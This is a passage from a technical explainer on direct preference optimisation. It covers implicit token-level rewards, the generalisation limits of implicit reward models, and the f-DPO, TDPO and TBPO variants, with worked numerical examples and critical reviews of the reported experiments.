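For "Bonjour", the log-ratio terms sum to 0.48 + 0.57 = 1.05, and adding the start value of 0.95 recovers the reward of 2.

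The start value is the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the original derivation, and it again cancels between the two responses in a pair. This leaves the difference between their log-ratios, and replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained gives the ordinary DPO loss.

The second derivation therefore doesn't change the training, but it shows that DPO isn't limited to rewards given at the end of a response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any assignment of rewards to tokens, some policy's log-ratios produce the same preferences and the same best policy. The proof requires both responses to start from the same prompt and run to their end.

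### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

A potential function $\Phi(s)$ assigns a number to every partial response. It can turn one token reward into another:

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] + r(s_t, a_t)$$

Over a whole response, the added terms telescope just as the values did. If Φ is zero at the end of every response, each total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all responses to the prompt, so the predicted preferences don't change. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policy doesn't change either.

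Three sets of token rewards for the French greeting show how different the accounts can be:

| Token rewards | "Bon" | "jour" after "Bon" | "day" after "Bon" | Total for "Bonjour" | Total for "Bonday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reward at the end | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Φ = 1.5 after "Bon", otherwise 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Implicit reward of the best policy (Φ = V*) | 0.48 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 1.05 | −0.95 |

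"Bonjour" scores 2 higher than "Bonday" in every row, so comparisons of finished answers can't show whether judges cared about the first token, the second or only the complete word. DPO's scores correspond to the last row because a policy's log-ratios always have the form of an advantage. These scores are one consistent way to divide the credit, but they don't measure what people valued in each token.

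The scores also depend on the reference model. If it already continued "Bon" with "jour" 99% of the time, the score of "jour" would fall from 0.57 to about 0.01 and that of "Bon" would rise to 0.57, even though the rewards had not changed. A token that was nearly certain to come next gets almost no credit. This makes sense for training, because the model had almost no choice to improve at that point, but it would mislead anyone who used the scores to judge which words are important.

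*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) acknowledges this ambiguity and adopts the log-ratio scores as a convention. Anyone who computes them with the same policy and reference model will get the same numbers.

### Altered summaries and beam search

To test whether a trained model assigns credit sensibly, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries and then altered some summaries by hand. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The altered summary gave the offer as 250,000 dollars and the job as a management position. The token scores singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere, so the first error hadn't spoiled the scores for the text after it. In two further examples, the scores singled out an invented "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that didn't belong in the summary.

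The evidence is three coloured texts with blatant factual errors, and there is no count of how often the scores find an error or raise a false alarm. Other researchers have published examples in which the scores do worse. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, where DPO gave high scores to line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected answer but did not single out the amounts of money that decided which was right. In an example from *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO's scores were nearly uniform. They were lower for a few wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13", but did not reflect subtler differences between the answers. Both works propose a competing method, so their choice of examples deserves the same caution.

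The stage of training may explain some of the disagreement. In Zhao, Wang and Wu's runs, the tokens with the largest scores early in DPO training overlapped only partly with those at the end. They suggest that the line-break result reflects an early stage of training, because the ranking of tokens gradually approaches the ranking at the final checkpoint. But the ranking must match the final one by the last step, whether or not the final one is right. They have stronger evidence that scores fluctuated more during training where the reference model was less sure of the next token (rank correlation 0.86), so a large score at such a position may be noise.

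Beam search gives a test with numbers. It builds a response while keeping several partial versions in play. With 5 beams, it extends the five most probable partial responses by one token and keeps the five most probable results. For the best policy, the equations above give a partial response of $K$ tokens the following log-probability:

$$\beta \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big) + V^*(s_K) - V^*(s_0)$$

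The right-hand side contains the rewards so far, a term for staying close to the reference model, and the value of what can still follow. The start value is the same for every candidate. Searching for probable text under the best policy is therefore equivalent to searching with a reward function and a value function. Other systems train separate models for these two functions.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this on 256 held-out prompts with DPO models trained at three values of β. GPT-4 compared each summary with the human-preferred one from the dataset. Moving from 1 beam to 5 raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Beyond 5 beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues consider this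 a sign of over-optimisation, in which a more thorough search finds text that the implicit reward overrates.

The gain at 5 beams fits the theory, but searching for more probable text might help for reasons unrelated to token credit. The reported results cover only DPO models, so they don't show how much beam search would have improved the reference model.

### Scores that follow the wording

If DPO learns what makes a response good, its implicit reward should also rank reworded responses correctly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the implicit reward with an explicit, separately trained reward model. Both fitted the training data about equally well, but on five datasets unlike the training data, the implicit reward was less accurate at picking the preferred answer, by 3% on average and 7% at most.

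Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and the same loss. The only difference was that the explicit models computed the score from a single vector for the whole text, while the implicit models computed it from the log-ratios of the actual tokens.

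Razin and colleagues first assume that training leaves the vectors for the text unchanged. Suppose the training pairs mark "yes" as better than "no", and the test is whether the model ranks "certainly" above "nope". An explicit reward model raises the score of any response whose vector is more like that of "yes" than that of "no". Such vectors tend to encode meaning, so the score of "certainly" should rise. In the implicit model, training changes only the token vectors of "yes" and "no". The raw scores of "certainly" and "nope" don't change, and their probabilities change by the same factor because all probabilities must still add up to 1. Their log-ratios remain equal, so the pair is a tie, which counts as an accuracy of 0.5. They prove this for one-token responses that never appear in the training data. The explicit model succeeds only if its vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

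Longer responses can do worse than tie. Each token $a$ of a new response interacts with each token $b$ of the chosen training response, through a coefficient that multiplies the inner product of the vectors for the preceding texts $s_a$ and $s_b$:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - \pi_\theta(a \mid s_b) - \pi_\theta(b \mid s_a) + \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_a)\,\pi_\theta(v \mid s_b)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. If "yes" and "sure" each have a probability of 0.45 after both texts and a third token has 0.10, the coefficient is +0.515 for "yes" with "yes" and −0.485 for "sure" with "yes". When the two texts have similar vectors, training that raises the reward of "yes" therefore lowers the reward of "sure", because both tokens are likely after either text.

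A controlled experiment in which all parameters were trainable confirmed this. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement in one of four handwritten forms, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. With these wordings, both kinds of reward model ranked every pair correctly, even for new prompts. With paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, which is so far below 50% that it means they had systematically reversed the preference. The result held across four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and several settings of β and the learning rate.

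Ordinary preference data gave a more mixed result. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs of general chat from UltraFeedback, or on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. The table shows average accuracy in ranking unseen pairs:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
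| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the clearest case, because the subject is the same but the solutions come from elsewhere, and the implicit models drop almost to chance. The chat results are weaker support. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 8.7 points and the implicit models' by only 4.4, so the gap is widest on unaltered test data. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording as well, because the unseen chat responses use different words from those in training. When models trained on chat ranked mathematics and code, the implicit ones were ahead by 10 points, which the theory doesn't explain.

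The experiments also give evidence against a common explanation for the gap in ranking accuracy, that an implicit reward model has the harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but produced no correct cycles when asked to write them. This is possible because the implicit reward measures only how an answer's probability changes relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, a correct answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion gains 0.23 in reward, but the model will still almost never generate it. The difficulty of writing good answers therefore doesn't account for the gap in ranking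 accuracy, though it may still hold back the policies that DPO trains.

### Representing token rewards and learning them

Rafailov and colleagues' proof concerns the token rewards a policy can represent, but the ones it learns depend on the training comparisons. If DPO learned the correct implicit reward for every possible response to a prompt, its token scores would also be correct, because the probabilities of all complete responses determine the probability of each token. But a comparison between two 100-token responses provides only one label for 200 token scores.

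In the French example, a comparison of "Bonjour" with "Goodday" constrains only the sum of the differences at both positions. The policy can satisfy it by favouring "Bon", by favouring "jour" after "Bon", or by any mixture of the two. A comparison of "Bonjour" with "Bonday" isolates the second token, because everything before it is the same. Most preference pairs contain two separately written answers that differ in many places. The model has to learn from other prompts which differences matter, and Razin and colleagues' results suggest that it relies on particular words to do this.

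ProcessBench measures how well such inference works in mathematics. A model reads a worked solution and must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and is low if either is low. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on labels for complete solutions only. It scored 72.1 on GSM8K problems, 46.0 on the harder MATH set, and 28.0 and 26.7 on two sets of olympiad-level problems. The GSM8K score is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the scoring rule and the threshold on that set.

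*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports lower averages for DPO, 23.2 when a step's score adds up all token log-ratios from the start of the solution and 27.8 when it adds up only those within the step. The two works use different scoring rules, so their averages aren't directly comparable. In both, the models learned something about where errors lie from labels for whole solutions, but too little to locate them reliably in difficult problems.

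A reward can rank whole responses accurately and still have this weakness. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward picked the correct one of two solutions more often than their own token-level reward model did. But when they used each one to provide token rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with DPO's rewards solved fewer problems.

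## What do token-level constraints add?

At each position of a stored response, DPO's loss depends on the probability of a single token, the one that the response contains. How the policy divides the remaining probability among the other tokens makes no difference. Suppose the reference model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the response in the data continues with the first. Policies A and B both raise that token to 0.7:

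| | Token 1 (in the data) | Token 2 | Token 3 | Log-ratio of token 1 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Policy B | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The position contributes the same log-ratio to DPO's loss under both policies, although B gives the third token almost no probability. A divergence between the full next-token distributions does distinguish the policies, and forward KL does so most clearly because it weights each token by its probability under the reference model, which was 20% for the third token. Token-level constraints add such a divergence to the loss at every position of the stored responses, so training has to keep the probabilities of the whole vocabulary in memory.

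### f-DPO: another divergence, still for whole responses

A method can change the divergence without going down to the token level. f-DPO, the method in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), replaces the reverse KL in the objective with another member of the family of f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function $f$, its generator:

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

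The generator $f(u) = u \log u$ gives reverse KL, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives forward KL. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, f-DPO also covers the Jensen-Shannon and α-divergences. Solving the new objective gives the reward as $\beta f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels when the two responses in a pair are compared. In practice, the derivative of the generator replaces the log-ratio, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

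For reverse KL the derivative is $\log u + 1$, the 1 cancels, and the result is DPO. For forward KL it is $-1/u$, and the margin between the two responses becomes

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

The earlier example pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, has a margin of 0.5 under DPO and 2.0 under this loss, both with β = 0.1. Nearly all of the 2.0 comes from the rejected response. From the start of training, when both ratios are 1, making the chosen response more likely can add at most β to the margin, but there is no limit to how much making the rejected response less likely can add. The margin grows even when both responses become less likely together, and at log-ratios of −5 and −10 it is about 2,200.

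A loss derived from forward KL doesn't necessarily produce a policy that covers the reference model's answers, because the mass-covering property belongs to the best policy and the loss depends on only two probabilities per pair. *Beyond Reverse KL* reports that reverse KL usually gives the best alignment but reduces diversity, and that other divergences trade some alignment for more diversity. The forward-KL score also did worse than DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics tests.

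### Deriving TDPO

TDPO, from Zeng and colleagues, starts with an objective for the next token. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far. $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z)$ is the reward still to come, on average, if $z$ is the next token and the reference model writes the rest. $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the average of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's own next tokens, and the advantage $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the difference between the two. At each prefix $s$ in the dataset, the policy should maximise

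$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[A_{\text{ref}}(s,z)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The penalty here is the usual reverse KL. The solution has the same form as in DPO, with one token in place of a response, and rearranging it gives

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

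DPO has one normalising constant per prompt, which cancels when the two responses are compared because they share it. TDPO has one per prefix, so once the responses diverge, the constants along the chosen response no longer cancel those along the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem with Se-DPO, which lets β vary by position.

Zeng and colleagues remove the constant within each position instead. $V_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is an average of Q-values that all contain $\beta \log Z(s)$, so it contains that term too:

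$$V_{\text{ref}}(s) = \beta \log Z(s) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Subtracting it from $Q_{\text{ref}}$ leaves

$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Forward KL enters here as a by-product of the algebra, and it centres the scores. If policy A from the first table is the best policy and β = 0.1, the three tokens have scaled log-ratios of 0.034, −0.041 and −0.069, which average −0.009 under the reference model. Adding 0.009 to each gives advantages of 0.043, −0.031 and −0.060, which average zero.

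The last step adds up the tokens. Zeng and colleagues assume that the reward for a response is the sum of its token rewards. As in the token-level derivation of DPO, that sum equals the value at the prompt plus the advantages of all the tokens, and the value at the prompt cancels within the pair. The KL terms add up to the sequential KL:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

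It measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model along one particular response. With $D_w$ and $D_l$ for the drift on the chosen and the rejected response, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ for their log-ratios as before, the first version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(h_w - h_l) - \beta(D_l - D_w)\big)\Big]$$

### Why two token-level derivations disagree

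In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues also started from token rewards and the Bradley-Terry model, but they derived the plain DPO loss. The two derivations differ in which policy they assume generates the rest of the response. TDPO computes the value of a token as if the reference model continues from there, so the target policy improves on the reference model by a single step at each position. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the best policy continues, and they solve for all positions jointly.

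The earlier French greeting, where "Bonjour" earns a reward of 2 and everything else earns nothing, shows the effect:

| | One-step improvement (TDPO1) | Fully optimal policy (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of choosing "Bon" | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Probability of "Bon" | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Probability of "jour" after "Bon" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of "Bonjour" | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Expected reward minus KL penalty | 0.94 | 0.95 |

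TDPO assigns "Bon" a value of 1 because the reference model would follow it with "jour" only half the time. The best policy would follow it with "jour" 88% of the time, which makes "Bon" worth more even after the KL penalty. TDPO's policy and the best policy agree on the second token because no token follows it.

The same difference explains the extra term in the loss. For the fully optimal policy, the value of a prefix is $\beta \log Z(s)$, and subtracting it leaves only the log-ratio. TDPO's value is a plain average, which is lower by β times the forward KL, so that amount remains after the subtraction. TDPO1 therefore isn't DPO with an added penalty. With unlimited data, both losses can fit the same preferences perfectly, but they lead to different policies, and TDPO1's policy does slightly worse on the objective that DPO and classical RLHF share.

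### A balance between two drifts

The KL terms in TDPO1 depend on the difference between two drifts, so they put no cap on either. Take the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 again, with β = 0.1. The last column shows the second version of the method, TDPO2, which halves the weight of the KL terms:

| Drift on chosen response | Drift on rejected response | DPO loss | TDPO1 loss | TDPO2 loss (α = 0.5) |
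|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 101 | 106 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

From the second row to the third, the drift on both responses grows by 100, but no loss changes. In the last row, more drift on the chosen response makes the TDPO losses lower than DPO's.

Zeng and colleagues designed the term to correct an imbalance. When they trained a model with DPO on film reviews, the sequential KL grew much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. TDPO1 raises the loss and the training weight of a pair as that gap widens. But they also noticed that it tends to increase drift on the chosen response, since that is another way to close the gap. TDPO2 blocks this route:

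$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(h_w - h_l) - \alpha\big(\beta D_l - \mathrm{sg}(\beta D_w)\big)\big)\Big]$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the drift on the chosen response as a constant when gradients are computed. The drift still affects how much the pair changes the model, but training no longer increases it to lower the loss. The weight α sets the strength of the whole KL term.

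The effect on single tokens is easiest to see if training can adjust the scores of the three tokens directly. The table shows how each loss pushes the scores when the current policy is B, which gives the tokens 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01. The numbers are in units of β times the pair's weight:

| Token in the data | Loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1, in a chosen response | DPO and TDPO2 | +0.30 | −0.29 | −0.01 |
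| Token 1, in a chosen response | TDPO1 | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Token 2, in a rejected response | DPO | +0.70 | −0.71 | +0.01 |
| Token 2, in a rejected response | TDPO1 | +0.50 | −0.70 | +0.20 |
| Token 2, in a rejected response | TDPO2 (α = 0.5) | +0.60 | −0.71 | +0.11 |

In the chosen response, DPO hardly pushes down the third token because the policy already gives it only 1%. TDPO1 keeps pushing it down with a strength of 0.20, its probability under the reference model, however rare it becomes. In the rejected response, DPO lowers the second token and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities under the policy, so nearly all of the increase goes to the first token. TDPO2 raises them in proportion to a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, which pushes the third token up about ten times as strongly as DPO does. TDPO2 therefore adds to DPO a pull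 back towards the reference model on rejected responses.

This pull shares the pair's weight, so it fades once the policy ranks the pair clearly. It also acts only after prefixes that occur in the data. At those prefixes it constrains every token in the vocabulary, one step beyond what DPO constrains, but it doesn't constrain what the policy writes after an unfamiliar token. Penalties on newly generated responses, as in HyPO, do constrain that text.

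Forward KL also increases only slightly when the policy shifts probability to tokens that were nearly impossible under the reference model. In the earlier example, where the policy moved half its probability to an answer that had been one in a million, the reverse KL was 6.2 but the forward KL is only 0.69. This is because forward KL depends on how much probability the other answers lost and hardly depends on where that probability went.

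TDPO1's KL terms are identical and cancel wherever the two responses have the same prefix, which is always the case at the first token. For pairs of single-token answers, such as "No" preferred over "Never", TDPO1 is therefore exactly DPO and gives no protection against probability moving to "Yes". TDPO2 does protect against this, because only one of its two identical terms produces a gradient. TDPO2 also did better in the experiments, but its stop-gradient and weight α are not part of the derivation, which supports TDPO1.

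### TDPO's own tests and later ones

Zeng and colleagues first repeated the film-review task from the DPO experiments, using GPT-2 Large and the IMDb dataset. At a given KL divergence, both versions of TDPO achieved higher reward than DPO, and TDPO2 achieved the highest. Values of α from 1 to 5 made the reward harder to optimise, and the later experiments used 0.5. They ran DPO only with β = 0.1 but tried several values of α for TDPO2, so DPO had fewer chances to reach a good trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

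The second test used Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, known as HH:

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

TDPO1 was hardly more accurate than DPO, but its entropy was much higher. TDPO2 improved on both measures, but both are hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues describe accuracy only as that of "generated responses relative to chosen completions", without a rule for when a new response counts as correct. Entropy, computed from 25 sampled responses per prompt, measures how uncertain the model is about what it writes. High entropy can mean varied responses, but a model that rambles also scores high. The table has no margins of error and no row for the model before preference training, so it doesn't show whether TDPO preserved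 the original diversity or raised entropy above its original level.

GPT-4 judged the remaining comparisons. On the HH test prompts, DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half their comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended, multi-turn questions, TDPO2 had the highest win rate against the fine-tuned model, PPO, DPO and TDPO1.

Later evidence is less consistent. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained larger models with TDPO as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, TDPO scored 0.9 points below DPO on Mistral 7B and 1.7 points above it on Llama 3 8B. The deficit on Mistral came mainly from GSM8K, where TDPO solved 28.7% of problems and DPO solved 34.9%. The two models were trained on different preference datasets, so either the model or the data could explain the reversal.

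Nguyen and colleagues didn't find the large gain in diversity. They measured diversity on 100 prompts with predictive entropy, the share of distinct words and the overlap between samples, and reported that TDPO, like DPO, made samples more alike. For dialogue, two AI judges compared each model's answers to 200 HH prompts with the dataset's preferred answers. TDPO won about 90% of the time with both judges, while DPO won 86% with one and 88% with the other. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 90% has a standard error of about two points, so this is weak evidence of a difference. The fine-tuned model without preference training won 91% of the time with one of the judges.

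*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) applies TDPO2's sequential-KL term to models that describe images, as one of several additions to DPO. With the full method, LLaVA-1.6 mentioned objects that weren't in the picture in 4.9% of its responses, compared with 11.0% with DPO. Removing the sequential-KL term raised the rate to 6.1%, a difference of three or four responses on a benchmark of about 300 cases. The term's formula in *CHiP* also has the opposite sign to TDPO2's. Taken literally, it rewards drift on the rejected response, so the result doesn't clearly support TDPO's mechanism, even if the code has the sign right.

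*SparsePO* (2024) included both versions of TDPO in comparisons on sentiment, summarisation, code and dialogue, a wider range of tasks than usual. According to *GAW-PO* (2026), most token-level methods have been tested either with AI judges on dialogue, safety and summarisation, or in a single domain.

### TBPO: a preference at every position

Nguyen and colleagues also object to TDPO on theoretical grounds. It is derived token by token, but its preference model still compares whole responses. The logistic function applies once, to the total over all tokens, and the label for the pair determines only that total. *GAW-PO* similarly observes that TDPO still gives all tokens equal weight. Both descriptions are correct. TDPO restricts how the policy treats alternative tokens at a position more than DPO does, but it has no more information than DPO about which token determined the judge's choice.

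Their own method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a separate preference at each position $t$. It pairs the $t$-th token of the chosen response with the $t$-th token of the rejected one:

$$P\big(y_t^w \succ y_t^l \mid s_t^w, s_t^l\big) = \sigma\big(S(s_t^w, y_t^w) - S(s_t^l, y_t^l)\big)$$

Here $s_t^w$ and $s_t^l$ are the texts before the two tokens. The score $S$ is $Q_{\text{ref}}$ in the variant TBPO-Q and $A_{\text{ref}}$ in TBPO-A, both as TDPO defines them. Replacing these scores with the policy's probabilities gives a margin for each position:

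$$m_t = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\right) - \beta \log w_t$$

The correction $w_t$ is needed because the two tokens follow different texts. If the chosen response is already going well, its next token has a high Q-value partly because of the text before it, so the token shouldn't get all the credit. In TBPO-Q, $\log w_t$ is the difference between the logs of the two normalising constants, $\log Z(s_t^l) - \log Z(s_t^w)$. A small network on top of the language model learns to predict them, and training this network doesn't change the language model.

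In TBPO-A, $\log w_t$ is the forward KL after the rejected prefix minus the forward KL after the chosen one. TBPO-A estimates each KL from a single token instead of summing over the vocabulary. If $\rho$ is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, the estimate is $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$. For policy A in the first table, the three tokens give estimates of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.19. Their average, weighted by the reference model's probabilities, is 0.09, which is the exact forward KL. A single estimate can be far off, and the average is right only if the tokens are sampled from the reference model.

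With the exact KL, TBPO-A's margin $m_t$ is position $t$'s contribution to the margin in TDPO1. For two responses of equal length and a logistic loss, the methods would differ only in the order of two operations:

$$\text{TDPO}_1:\; -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t m_t\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{TBPO-A}:\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t -\log \sigma(m_t)$$

TDPO1 lets a strong position make up for a weak one. TBPO trains each position to rank its own two tokens.

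The experiments use another loss from a broader family, built on Bregman divergences, which measure the error of an estimated ratio. At the published settings, the loss at a position is $(e^{-m_t} - 1 - m_t)/4$. The size of its gradient with respect to the margin $m_t$ is $(1 + e^{-m_t})/4$, which starts at 0.5, as in DPO, but never falls below 0.25, so training keeps separating tokens that the policy already ranks clearly. The baseline BPO, which applies losses from the same family to whole responses, gives some idea of how much the shape of the loss matters.

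The table shows averages over the six benchmarks:

| Method | Unit of preference | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | Response | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| BPO | Response | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TDPO | Response | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO without the correction ($w_t = 1$) | Token | not tested | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | Token | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | Token | 60.73 | 70.50 |

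Both variants beat every baseline on both models. BPO scores below DPO, so the shape of the loss alone probably doesn't explain their lead. The gains over DPO include four to five points on GSM8K and, on Llama, eight points on ARC's science questions. On MT-Bench, two AI judges gave TBPO-Q win rates of 66% and 68% against TDPO, and 73% and 77% against DPO, although the judges agreed on only 71% of individual comparisons.

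These results come from one team testing its own method. The baselines used β = 0.1 and a single learning rate, with other settings taken from the original papers. In the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, tuning β alone greatly changed the results of some methods, so part of a four-point lead could come from settings that happen to suit TBPO.

### Does a label for the response hold for every token?

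TBPO assumes a preference probability at each token position, which the data can't confirm because the judges compared only whole responses. Suppose two responses have two tokens each, and the chosen response has a much better first token and a slightly worse second one, with true margins of +3 and −1. Under the whole-response model, judges prefer the chosen response with probability $\sigma(3 - 1) = 0.88$. TBPO applies their verdict at both positions, so the chosen response's second token is also labeled the winner 88% of the time, although the assumed probability at that position is only $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. If the policy can fit the labels exactly, it learns a margin of +2 at both positions, which wrongly ranks the slightly worse second token above the better one.

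Nguyen and colleagues model the probability that the chosen response wins up to position $t$ as the product of its winning probabilities at all positions so far. In the example, the product is $0.95 \times 0.27 = 0.26$ for the chosen response and $0.05 \times 0.73 = 0.03$ for the rejected one. These don't add up to 1 because in the remaining 71% of cases each response wins one position. The product is the probability of winning at every position, but a judge comparing two answers only reports which is better overall. For a response that wins each of 100 positions with probability 0.9, this probability is about 1 in 38,000.

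Pairing tokens by position causes another problem. Suppose the chosen answer is "The answer is 12" and the rejected one is "So the answer is 15", with one token per word or number. The extra word shifts the rest of the rejected answer by one place, so TBPO compares "12" with "is" at the fourth position. TBPO also stops at the end of the shorter response, so "15", the token that made the answer wrong, never enters the loss.

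Nguyen and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They write that TBPO doesn't simply treat the response's label as a definite label for each position, because each comparison depends on the preceding text and the correction reduces the mismatch between prefixes. They also call the method a surrogate and don't claim that better local choices always make a better response. But the correction changes only how large the margin already is, and the loss still pushes it in favour of the chosen response's token at every position. Their proof that TBPO recovers the best token-level policy assumes the token-level preference model, so it can't justify that model.

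A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend: the label at a position is a noisy sign of where the response is heading. Over many pairs, a token that tends to lead to winning responses will appear on the winning side more often than one that tends to lead to losing ones. Tokens that are equally common on both sides get mixed labels, which largely cancel. A model can therefore learn from these labels much as a value model learns from final rewards. The resulting association between a token and eventual success doesn't show that the judge preferred the token itself, and it depends on the model's ability to generalise across prompts, as DPO's token scores do.

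The ablation without the correction fits this reading. It compares tokens after different prefixes as if the prefixes didn't matter, which the theory rules out, but it still beat DPO by 2.1 points on Llama. The correction added another two points. This suggests that labels at every position can help even when the model behind them is wrong. Length is a competing explanation. TBPO averages over positions and ignores the end of the longer response, which removes much of the reward for writing more, and its answers were shorter than those of the other methods. The published ablations don't separate this effect from that of token-level preference.

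Training with wrong labels shows more directly how the premise can hurt performance. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs, the two TBPO variants each lost 2.9 points on Llama, more than two-fifths of their gain over fine-tuning. Swapping a pair reverses the comparison at every token position. Both variants still scored above DPO trained on clean labels, but Nguyen and colleagues did not train DPO or TDPO on swapped labels, so it remains open whether TBPO is more sensitive to them than those methods are.

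## How do methods decide which tokens should count more?

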